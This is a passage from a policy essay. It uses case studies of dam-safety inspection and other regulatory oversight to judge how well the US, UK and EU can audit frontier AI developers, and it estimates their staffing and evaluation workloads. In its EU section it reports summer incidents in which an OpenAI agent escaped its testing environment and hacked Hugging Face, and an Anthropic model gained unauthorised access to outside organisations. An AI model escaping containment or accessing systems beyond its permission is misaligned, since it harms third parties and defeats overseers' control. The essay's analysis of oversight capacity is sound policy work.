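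Dams need repair grants as well as staff, but the grants show how attention to dams fades. By 2025 the money was about to run out, and Trumble said the governor's proposed budget didn't appear to include any more. Floods in 2026 then cost taxpayers at least $5 million, according to Kelly House's *In Michigan, 100K Live Downstream of Old, Decrepit Dams* (2026). Within months the legislature had voted for $9 million in repairs, the four extra staff and the stalled reforms.

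### Programmes that can't make their own case

Michigan's programme was also badly placed to ask for help before 2020. It had no budget of its own because it belonged to a larger unit that also did hydrologic studies. Its manager spent only 25 to 30% of his time on dams and had little say in the budget. ASDSO's reviewers found no annual report, no formal planning of the workload, and no mention of public safety in the department's mission statement. They said the programme wasn't completing all the work the law required, mainly because it had too few people, and that it didn't seem to be respected as a vital part of the department.

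Two engineers covering a whole state have little time to write the report that would show they are overloaded. Without that report, nobody above them has a figure to put in a budget request, so the shortage tends to continue. The reviewers praised the staff as dedicated and found their morale excellent, but this may also have made the shortage less obvious to the people they worked for.

Texas did better than Michigan, and without a dam failure on the scale of Edenville. The State Auditor's Office published its criticisms of the programme in 2020. In 2021 TCEQ had 26 staff in the programme and asked for at least 37. By June 2025 it had 36, about five years after the audit. Michigan took roughly as long after the Edenville failure to reach eight staff.

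The audit's effect in Texas is hard to isolate, because Edenville failed in the same year, which may have helped TCEQ's request, and Texas had seen many floods of its own. Still, Michigan's 2006 audit brought it no new engineers before the flood. That audit was informal and came from an outside association, while the Texas audit came from the state's own auditor and TCEQ followed it with a specific request for staff.

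## What more inspectors can and cannot achieve

Michigan's 2026 budget pays for about five times as many dam safety staff as the state had when the Edenville Dam failed. It is hard to measure how much safer this makes people downstream, because dams seldom fail. States reported about 26 failures a year among roughly 86,500 regulated dams. A trial could assign extra inspections at random to half of those dams. If the inspections prevented 9% of failures, the trial would have to run for about 140 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

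The best evidence therefore comes from fields where things go wrong more often. Even there, comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones is unreliable. Agencies send inspectors where they expect trouble, so inspected sites can look more dangerous even if the visits help. Statistical matching doesn't dependably remove this bias, according to a briefing on workplace safety research, *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). A useful study needs inspections to vary for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the sites are.

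### Two cases where inspection made a difference

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picks some of the workplaces it inspects. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. If both figures are right, the average injury cost about 19% less, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries especially. The researchers found no effect on jobs or wages, and no fall in sales or credit ratings.

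This is strong evidence that a visit does some good at an ordinary workplace. It doesn't show what would happen if the agency doubled its staff, since the extra inspectors might go to safer workplaces or return to ones they had just seen. (Nor did the finding keep Cal/OSHA fully staffed. The State Auditor later found nearly a third of its posts vacant, according to a column by injured workers' lawyers in WorkCompCentral.)

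An office move in the 1980s shows the effect of losing inspectors most clearly. The federal board that supervised savings and loans, which are banks that mostly make home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the supervision department's 48 employees left instead of relocating. Most of the other 11 were junior administrators, and two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions. The department had less than a quarter of its staff left, which made it about as short of staff as Michigan's dam safety programme in 2020, when the programme had a staffing gap of 4.8.

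The savings and loans responded by taking more risk. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that they made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, all of which made them more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close institutions that were already insolvent. In 1986 the board sent 250 staff from other regions for six weeks of intensive examinations. The additional risk-taking stopped after the staff arrived, as Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) reported in an early version of the paper.

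In a conference discussion of the paper, Manela (2018) pointed out that bad economic conditions can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time, so the local economy could have been to blame. But here the staff left because their office moved, and Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) found none of the same patterns at similar institutions under a different supervisor. Together with the timing, this makes a fairly convincing case that the loss of supervision was the cause.

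The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to dams. A bank can change its lending within weeks of noticing that nobody is watching, whereas a neglectful dam owner mostly lets the dam deteriorate slowly. AI developers are more like the banks because they can change a model or a safeguard at any time.

### Why extra inspections did little in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that researchers ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, involving 960 industrial plants. The regulator had been inspecting many plants less often than its own rules required. For a randomly chosen group, it raised inspections to the required minimum, which roughly doubled the rate. The paper found that these plants complied only slightly better.

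In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that a plant's chance of getting an inspection, and of getting a citation for breaking the pollution rules, more than doubled in this group. But the extra visits didn't make the regulator any better at finding the extreme polluters. An agency that judged itself by the usual measures of completed inspections and citations would have counted the trial as a success. Dam programmes could make the same mistake, because the share of inspections completed on schedule is one of the main figures that states report.

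The main explanation is that the regulator already had some idea which plants polluted most. When inspectors could choose, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated, using a model fitted to the trial, that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The extra visits mostly went to plants that inspectors had sensibly chosen to visit rarely.

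Random selection can't be the whole explanation, however, because Cal/OSHA's inspections were random too. The consequences of a visit probably mattered as well. Duflo and colleagues (2014) found that the costs of regulation in Gujarat fell largely on extremely polluting plants, so a plant cited for an ordinary violation may have had little to fear. Violations were also hard to detect. The regulator had poor information on pollution even when it chose which plants to inspect, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An unguarded machine is easier to spot than an emission that varies from day to day, and usually cheaper to fix.

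The starting points differed too. Cal/OSHA's random visits reached workplaces that might otherwise have had none, and the Dallas move took away nearly all the experienced supervisors at once. Gujarat added visits to a system that was already concentrating on the worst plants. The first few inspectors probably achieve more than the next few, so adding one engineer should help a programme with two engineers more than a programme with 80.

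The work that new dam inspectors are assigned matters as well as their number. A new engineer who follows up on high-hazard dams already rated poor or unsatisfactory will probably prevent more harm than one who inspects dams in good repair more often. Some random inspections are still worthwhile because they can reveal problems that inspectors don't expect, but a small programme shouldn't spend most of its time on them.

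### Oroville: half a century of inspections

The Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest in the United States. The California Department of Water Resources owns it, and the department's own Division of Safety of Dams and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulate it. Both regulators and the owner inspected the dam regularly, and outside consultants reviewed it about every five years.

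On February 7, 2017, water passed through cracks and joints in the main spillway's concrete chute, lifted a slab and washed out the weak rock beneath. Operators then limited the flow down the damaged chute, partly to protect the power station. The lake rose over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history, and the hillside below eroded so fast that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

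The Independent Forensic Team (2018) that investigated the Oroville Dam spillway failure concluded that more frequent physical inspections would probably not have uncovered the problems. Inspectors often viewed the chute from a deck where they could see only its upper, flat section, but a closer look would have shown them cracks and crumbling concrete that they already knew about and didn't consider serious. Large flows from the drains under the chute had puzzled engineers in 1969, but inspectors recorded them for decades with little or no concern because they never changed much.

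The files contained evidence that might have alarmed them. Geologists had described deeply weathered rock at the site in 1962. In a 2005 memorandum, the owner nevertheless called the emergency spillway's hillside solid bedrock, although the attached drilling records suggested otherwise. FERC received the memorandum, but the investigators found no sign that the agency noticed the contradiction. A 2009 study assumed 3 to 4 feet of erodible soil, although its own table listed soil and weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet.

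In 2014 a team of specialists considered a failure of Oroville's spillway chute much like the one that happened three years later. They ruled it out, mainly because they thought the rock wouldn't erode and the reservoir would stay in place. Investigators of the later failure doubted that any true spillway expert had ever played a significant part in designing, inspecting or repairing the dam's spillways. They also found no record that anyone had reviewed the chute's design, construction and performance in detail since it opened.

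Staffing was still part of the problem. Both regulators had heavy workloads for their staff, and government hiring rules made it hard to attract and keep good people. The investigators acknowledged that adding reviews of old records to state programmes would take more resources. ASDSO's reviewers in Michigan allowed 10 person-days to check an owner's in-depth re-evaluation of a high-hazard dam, against two for an ordinary inspection report. If every state-regulated high-hazard dam had such a re-evaluation once a decade, checking them would take about 57 full-time-equivalent staff, or roughly a ninth of the inspectors states now have. States could afford that, but the new staff would need to know how to read a geological report and have time to do it.

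California has since changed its law along these lines. Section 6102.5 of the California Water Code now requires inspections to include a review of the available geological data, and it requires owners to show every three years that critical spillway controls work fully.

### Edenville had two defects

Michigan had regulated the Edenville dam for only 20 months when it failed. FERC had overseen the dam for about three decades before that, until it revoked the owner's hydropower licence in September 2018. The failure therefore can't be put down simply to Michigan's thin staffing.

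In the 1920s, the dam's builders departed from the design and left its earth embankment with loose sand and a slope that was too steep. On May 19, 2020, with the lake about 3 feet above its previous record, the wet sand suddenly lost its strength, the slope gave way and the dam failed. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) calls this loss of strength static liquefaction. It is rare in dams that store water, and engineers seldom looked for it.

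They didn't need to look for it to find the danger, though. An ordinary calculation of the slope's stability would have shown that it fell well short of the recommended margin. Engineers had done that calculation at only two places along 6,000 feet of embankment, neither in the stretch that failed. Test drilling had repeatedly found loose sand, but until 2005 the people responsible for the dam believed the builders had compacted it.

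The repair would also have been affordable. The owners had already flattened or supported the slope elsewhere on the dam, and France and colleagues conclude that they could have paid to do the same here. (A lawyer for the last owner told Bridge Michigan that the company couldn't afford the repairs a dam of that age needed. He was talking about missing drains.)

Engineers had known about the other defect since 1978: the spillways couldn't pass the largest flood thought possible at the site. An upgrade would have cost $5 million to $10 million, more than the dam's power sales could support. FERC pressed successive owners to do the work, but any penalty it could impose would have cut their income and made the upgrade even less likely. When FERC revoked the licence, it lost its authority over the dam, and the spillways remained as they were. According to House (2022), the investigators said that,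 with hindsight, FERC should have worked out a repair plan with the owner and the group representing lakeside residents.

After that, more state engineers using the usual methods would probably not have found the weak slope. The state's inspection in October 2018 described the embankments as "well maintained" with "no visible signs of significant distress", according to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank. That may well have been accurate about the surface. To find the loose sand, somebody would have had to read the old drilling records and ask for a new calculation covering the whole embankment.

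The state didn't have those records at first and had to file freedom of information requests to get material from FERC. By late January 2020, its staff had reached a preliminary view that the spillways probably didn't meet the state's standard, according to EGLE's *Edenville Dam Failure Frequently Asked Questions*. That was 15 months after the first inspection. A larger team might have reached that view sooner, but the owner still wouldn't have had the money for a new spillway.

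Michigan could have demanded a much lower lake. Unlike FERC, it could order an owner to breach a dam even without an emergency, and could do the work itself if necessary. A breach would have removed the danger, but residents who wanted to keep their lake would have fought it. A modest lowering might not have been enough. France and colleagues estimate that keeping the lake at its winter level through May and opening the gates fully would have reduced the peak by about 1.4 feet, and they couldn't tell whether that would have saved the dam. So more state staff would have had some chance of preventing the disaster, mainly if they had quickly issued a drastic order, but better technical work in the previous three decades would have had a much larger chance.

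The Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order on Liability* (April 2026) rejected claims by several thousand people that the state had in effect taken their property. The judge found that the state hadn't controlled the dam's operation, and that the evidence didn't show high water to be a substantial cause of the dam's failure, though the forensic team thought the record lake level had almost certainly contributed. The ruling doesn't settle whether the state should have employed more engineers, because under Michigan law such a claim requires harmful government action, and a failure to act isn't enough.

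### California's unused penalties

After Oroville, California's legislature gave the Department of Water Resources power to fine dam owners who break safety rules, put liens on their property and restrict their reservoirs. The state also has by far the largest dam safety budget in the country. Yet the department has never taken punitive action against an owner who failed to fix a violation, according to a State Auditor's report. Rachel Becker of CalMatters described the report in *Dozens of California Dams Need Repair as El Niño Winter Draws Closer*, which the news site Lost Coast Outpost carried in October 2026.

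The auditor counted 57 dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition in May 2026, out of more than 1,220 that the state regulates. The 40 riskiest could endanger up to 1.5 million people if they failed. One dam has had a 47-foot-wide hole in its spillway for more than 30 years. The number of dams in poor condition had risen, partly because of good inspection, and will probably keep rising as engineers reassess old dams. The auditor praised the inspection programme. State engineers were finding problems and had referred the owners of 44 dams for enforcement by April.

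To explain the lack of penalties, the department told the auditor that it hadn't been able to staff an enforcement branch adequately and wasn't confident it could afford to defend its actions at a hearing. It also didn't finish writing the enforcement rules until 2022. Lack of money is a plausible reason for caution, but it is hard to accept as a full explanation given the amount of work involved. At the 15 person-days per case that ASDSO's reviewers allowed in Michigan, 44 cases would occupy about three people for a year. Contested hearings would take longer and need lawyers, and those involving a large owner might take many times as much work. Even so, a programme of this size could presumably have pursued one or two of the worst cases.

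Besides penalizing owners, a state can reduce the danger by ordering them to keep less water behind their dams. California has done this at dozens of troubled dams, which protects people downstream whether or not the owners ever pay for repairs. But the auditor found that if an owner still refused to comply, the law didn't let the state act until the dam posed an emergency-level danger.

Many owners couldn't pay for repairs. The auditor cited estimates of about $28 billion to repair the state's substandard dams. In 2024, voters approved $464 million for a repair programme, less than 2% of that. State law has never required owners to save for repairs, and the fees they pay the state go towards inspection. In a CalMatters story carried by LAist, Shawn Jones of the Division of Safety of Dams said his staff were "finding deficiencies faster than the dam owners can address" them. More inspectors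 would widen the gap between deficiencies found and deficiencies fixed. Fines could widen it too if owners paid them with money needed for repairs, which was the problem FERC had at Edenville.

### Five conditions for inspection to reduce risk

These cases suggest five conditions to check before approving more inspection posts. Failure to meet any one of them can delay the work, even if the other four are met.

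| Condition | What to check | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough staff | Whether the agency completes its required work and reaches the riskiest sites first | Savings and loans after the move to Dallas |
| Technical depth | Whether staff can recognise the defects that matter, including ones not visible on a site visit | Oroville's spillways; Edenville's embankment; pollution monitoring in Gujarat |
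| Legal power | Whether the agency can reduce a danger before it becomes an emergency | FERC at Edenville; California, if an owner keeps refusing |
| Willingness to use it | Whether the agency has ever penalised or restricted anyone, and how soon after finding the problem | Fines and liens in California |
| An owner able to pay | Where the money for the repair would come from if the owner obeyed | Edenville's spillways; many of California's dams |

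An agency can apply the list by recording what is holding up the repair of each serious defect it knows about. If most are waiting for an engineer to review a report, it needs engineers. If the reviews are finished and nobody has acted on them, it needs enforcement officers and lawyers, or a director willing to back them. If the owners can't pay, the remedy is grants or loans, or a decision to drain some reservoirs. This won't reveal defects nobody has found, so the agency should also have specialists examine a few supposedly sound sites in depth. If specialists had done that at Oroville, they might have found the borehole records.

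Repairing a dam can cost far more than hiring an inspector. Michigan estimated that each new dam safety post would cost about $150,000 a year, so Edenville's spillway upgrade would have cost as much as employing one engineer for 33 to 67 years. California's repair bill was more than a thousand times its annual dam safety budget. Hiring an inspector is a cheap solution when a defect has gone unnoticed and the owner can afford to fix it, as with Edenville's embankment. When the problem is paying for a repair that costs millions, another inspector will mostly confirm a defect that is already known.

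Some of the conditions also depend on staffing. California blamed its lack of penalties partly on unfilled enforcement posts, and a detailed review of old records takes many more person-days than a walk along the crest of a dam. A shortage of inspectors can therefore lead to shallow reports or unused powers even when every visit happens on time. But hiring more people won't give an agency authority that the legislature has withheld. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, for example, could double its number of evaluators and still be unable to make an AI developer submit a model for testing.

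## What governments can audit AI developers with today

Three government bodies do most of the official testing and supervision of frontier AI models. CAISI in the United States has $10 million a year and no legal power to demand access to a model. AISI in the United Kingdom has about eight times as much money but also lacks that power. The European Union's AI Office can demand access and fine a company that refuses, but only about 70 of its staff work in the two teams closest to that work. In early December 2026, the European Commission was still deciding whether to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. A few US states also have AI safety laws, which rely mainly on fines.

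| Body | Resources | If a developer refuses access | Time with a model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | It can't insist, though the White House can apply pressure | By agreement |
| AISI | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | It can test only what is already public | By agreement; none for at least one model in September 2026 |
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, 72 of them in compliance and AI safety | It can fine the company up to 3% of turnover, and in extreme cases the Commission can withdraw the model | No guaranteed period |
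| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly the attorneys general's existing offices | Only Illinois will require an audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation | No guaranteed period |

### CAISSI's difficult year

CAISSI's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. At the $150,000 a year that Michigan expected to spend on each dam safety post, $10 million would pay for about 67 people and leave nothing for computing. AI specialists cost more than dam engineers, so CAISSI can probably afford far fewer.

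The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also served as the centre's acting director. Other staff have left too. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

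The centre is still working despite the lack of reports. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for public and private customers, released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions on topics such as synthesis, where the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right. The best got about two-thirds. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially harmful still answered it in most cases.

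The first test from CAISSI and Scale appeared 20 months after they announced their partnership in February 2025. The delay matters less because testers can use the same questions on many models. But a Scale executive told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so the company kept the questions private. He also said Scale could easily build similar tests in any field the government chose. Hiring a company to write tests is a sensible way for a small agency to stretch its budget, and Michigan's reviewers similarly wanted a consulting firm to read some of the dam reports. The agency still needs enough experts of its own to judge whether the tests are good.

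In July, NIST launched a second project, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Both projects produce evaluations, so the government would not learn from either whether a developer's weights are secure or whether its staff follow the company's safety policy.

### The White House has the leverage

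If a developer refused to give CAISI a model, the centre would have to ask someone else in government for help. In 2026 the White House showed that it could influence who gets frontier models, but its legal authority to do so is much less clear than the EU's.

In July, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun choosing which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House didn't give approval for private companies' releases. A company might still find it hard to tell such a request from an order. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report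 that the government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The White House has also become more involved in running CAISI. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, quotes no public announcement of the plan. But two former officials separately told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

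Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. CAISI's results may well have more effect on a release if they go straight to people who can call a developer directly. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether its findings were sound or whether anyone acted on them. Companies also can't know in advance what result would lead the White House to object.

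In September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact that has no announced method of checking compliance. On October 9 his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Incident reports would help an auditor decide where to look, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

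### AISI has money and expertise, but no right of access

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no separate status as a regulator. Based on the ratio given by the Associated Press, its budget is about $80 million a year. Stan reports that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models.

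In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of its current budget, and would increase its yearly spending by half if spread over four years.

The institute has produced a good deal with its resources. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Other national institutes, including the American one, and independent evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. Government testers elsewhere therefore don't have to build the same tools themselves, which helps a body with CAISSI's budget.

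But in September 2026 AISI lost early access to new American models and had no legal means of getting it back. The US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to some US organisations without giving it to AISI. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI couldn't test those either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

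The US government reversed its request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's September 24 report of the request and the Telegraph's October 11 report of the reversal. The interruption was longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report.

The episode exposed a weakness that more staff wouldn't fix. AISI needs the developer's consent, and for an American developer it may need Washington's as well. The US request also made the better-funded institute wait for a review by a government whose own testing centre has an eighth of its budget. (CAISSI wasn't necessarily doing that review alone, since other agencies also examine models.)

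Compulsory access would need a new law from Parliament, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The government announced plans for some legislative changes on AI security in October, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), but a general promise to legislate doesn't give AISI a right to see models. An access law could probably make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. If the US government then told an American company to withhold the model, the company would have to disobey one government or stay out of the British market. AISI would still be in a better position than if it had nothing to enforce, though Britain is a small enough market that some developers might delay their release there.

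If a developer refused today, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test the product after its release, with the company's filters switched on. It could also study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI has found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Testing open models therefore gives a rough idea of what closed ones could do some months ago, but it can't be used to assess a particular company's safeguards or security.

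Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on testing before release. They want it to help private British testing firms meet a common standard, and to do more research on problems such as how to verify and trace what AI agents do. Both proposals seem worthwhile, and the research would depend less on developers' goodwill. Neither would replace early access, though, because a dangerous ability may matter most in the weeks when only the developer knows about it.

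AISI said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Compulsory access would let AISI's staff examine more models, but it wouldn't give them the methods they lack.

### The EU's powers, four months in

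The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, possibly until December 2027, but that proposal didn't directly affect the Office's powers to investigate model developers, as Lawfare explains.

The Office began using them within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The news site Forkast gives the date as August 29 and reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

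The hardest case so far concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the EU AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 and could open investigations as early as that month.

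This is slow compared with how quickly the companies release models. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models on a single day in September. But a regulator has to collect evidence that would survive a challenge, and the Office had held its powers for only four months. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Hiring more model testers wouldn't settle that legal question.

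A developer that refused to cooperate would still face more serious consequences in the EU than in Britain. The EU can fine a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover up to €300 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission hasn't yet had to show that it would do so.

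Political pressure may make the EU reluctant to do so. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The EU's powers could go unused, as California's dam penalties have.

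### How many people enforce the EU rules?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. Many of them do other work, such as promoting AI research and its use in Europe. The compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. Touzet counted about 35 people working on enforcement, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36. Both figures probably cover just one of the two teams.

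The safety team doesn't seem to have grown as the new powers approached. Some months earlier, the Commission said that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two figures may not count exactly the same people, but they make a large increase unlikely.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended in a report that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Against that target, the staffing gap is a factor of 2.2 if both teams count and 4.6 if only about 35 people do. The higher figure is close to Michigan's in 2020, but both probably overstate today's shortage because the target is for 2030.

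The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If it filled them all with people who supervise these models, the gap would fall to between 1.5 and 2.2. It can also use outside evaluators, so its headcount doesn't strictly limit how much testing it can do, but its own staff would have to defend any decision based on the evaluators' results.

The number of staff available for each company depends on how many companies they cover. If 35 people had to follow up on requests to more than 30 companies, each company would get about one official, compared with about seven if they worked only on the five or so American frontier developers. Touzet recommends concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, much as a small dam programme visits high-hazard dams first. The EU is likely to learn more from one thorough investigation than from 30 superficial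 ones.

### State laws rely on lawyers

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's AI safety disclosure law, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, which also creates an AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires the state to test models itself.

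An attorney general's office doesn't need to hire AI specialists to sue a company that publishes no safety policy. To show that a published policy is misleading, it would need someone who could examine the model or the company's records, or an insider willing to talk. These laws may therefore work reasonably well when a company fails to publish a required document, but poorly when the document is inaccurate.

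Illinois will go further from 2028, when it starts requiring yearly private audits. But the penalties in all three states are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty for skipping an audit would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation would be less than 0.6%. A company might well worry more about the bad publicity than the fine.

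### Time with a model before release

AI developers in the United States, Britain and the EU don't need the equivalent of a dam permit to release a model. CAISI and AISI get as much time to test models as they can negotiate with developers. The EU can demand access to a model for an evaluation, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the evaluation. Illinois's yearly audits won't be tied to releases either.

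AISI had no time with Mythos 5.1 before its release. Even the least demanding audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks to a few months per system. With only a few days, testers can run tests they have already prepared and report obvious problems, but they are unlikely to have time to investigate a strange result or check whether the company's fixes worked.

Early access matters partly because open models later catch up with closed ones. If an open model matches a closed one's hacking abilities four to seven months later, governments have about that long to fix the systems it could attack, assuming they learn of the danger when the closed model comes out. After that, anyone can download a comparable model, and no regulator can recall the copies. Losing 17 days would take up about a seventh of a four-month warning. AISI measured the four-to-seven-month lag only for hacking,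 and it may be longer or shorter for other dangers.

### How far the developers outspend their auditors

CAISSI's budget is at most 2% of the yearly revenue of any company that the Illinois audit law covers, and AISI's is at most 16%. The largest developers earn far more than the law's $500 million minimum, so both budgets are a much smaller share of their revenue.

This doesn't prove that the auditors have too little money, because they don't need to be able to train a frontier model. An engineer could have found the weak slope at Edenville Dam without being able to pay for a new dam.

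But a few of the auditor's costs rise with the developer's spending. Testers have to run large models many times, and they compete with the developers for staff. They also have to keep up with releases. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least six models that drew government attention or led to disputes over testing: Mythos, Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The count excludes other developers' models and the changes these two companies made to models already in use.

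## Estimating the AI audit workload and the lag

A government body would need about 50 staff of its own to audit the five or so American frontier developers. This is a middle estimate, and the range is wide, from about 11 to about 170, mainly because evaluators rarely publish how long an evaluation takes. The growth of the workload matters as much as its initial size. If the work doubled every year, an agency that hired as fast as Michigan did after its dam failures would still fall further behind.

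### How long real evaluations take

The most useful published figure comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. That comes to about 138 person-days. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

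All of this work went into the single question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A full audit would cover much more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so other auditors can't save much time by starting from the published version. The assessment also has no price, because METR took no payment and Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

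Some reviews are much smaller. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitors its own AI agents. If four people took part, which is a guess, the testing took 60 person-days.

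AISI's record suggests a loose upper limit of about 1,560 person-days to test each system. This assumes that 100 technical staff did nothing but test the 30 or so systems that AISI studied in its first two years. The true figure must be far lower, because AISI also does a lot of research and probably had fewer staff at first.

How long a review takes also matters. METR (2026) published its review of a February 11 report on Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, about a month later. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15 but was not published until November 5, 16 weeks after that date. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time the review was published, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1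 and Opus 5.5.

Extra staff would shorten only part of that delay, because an auditor has to wait for the company at each exchange. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist, asked follow-up questions in writing and on calls, and commented on its redactions. An early draft of the review listed six significant problems and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime.

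### From person-days to posts

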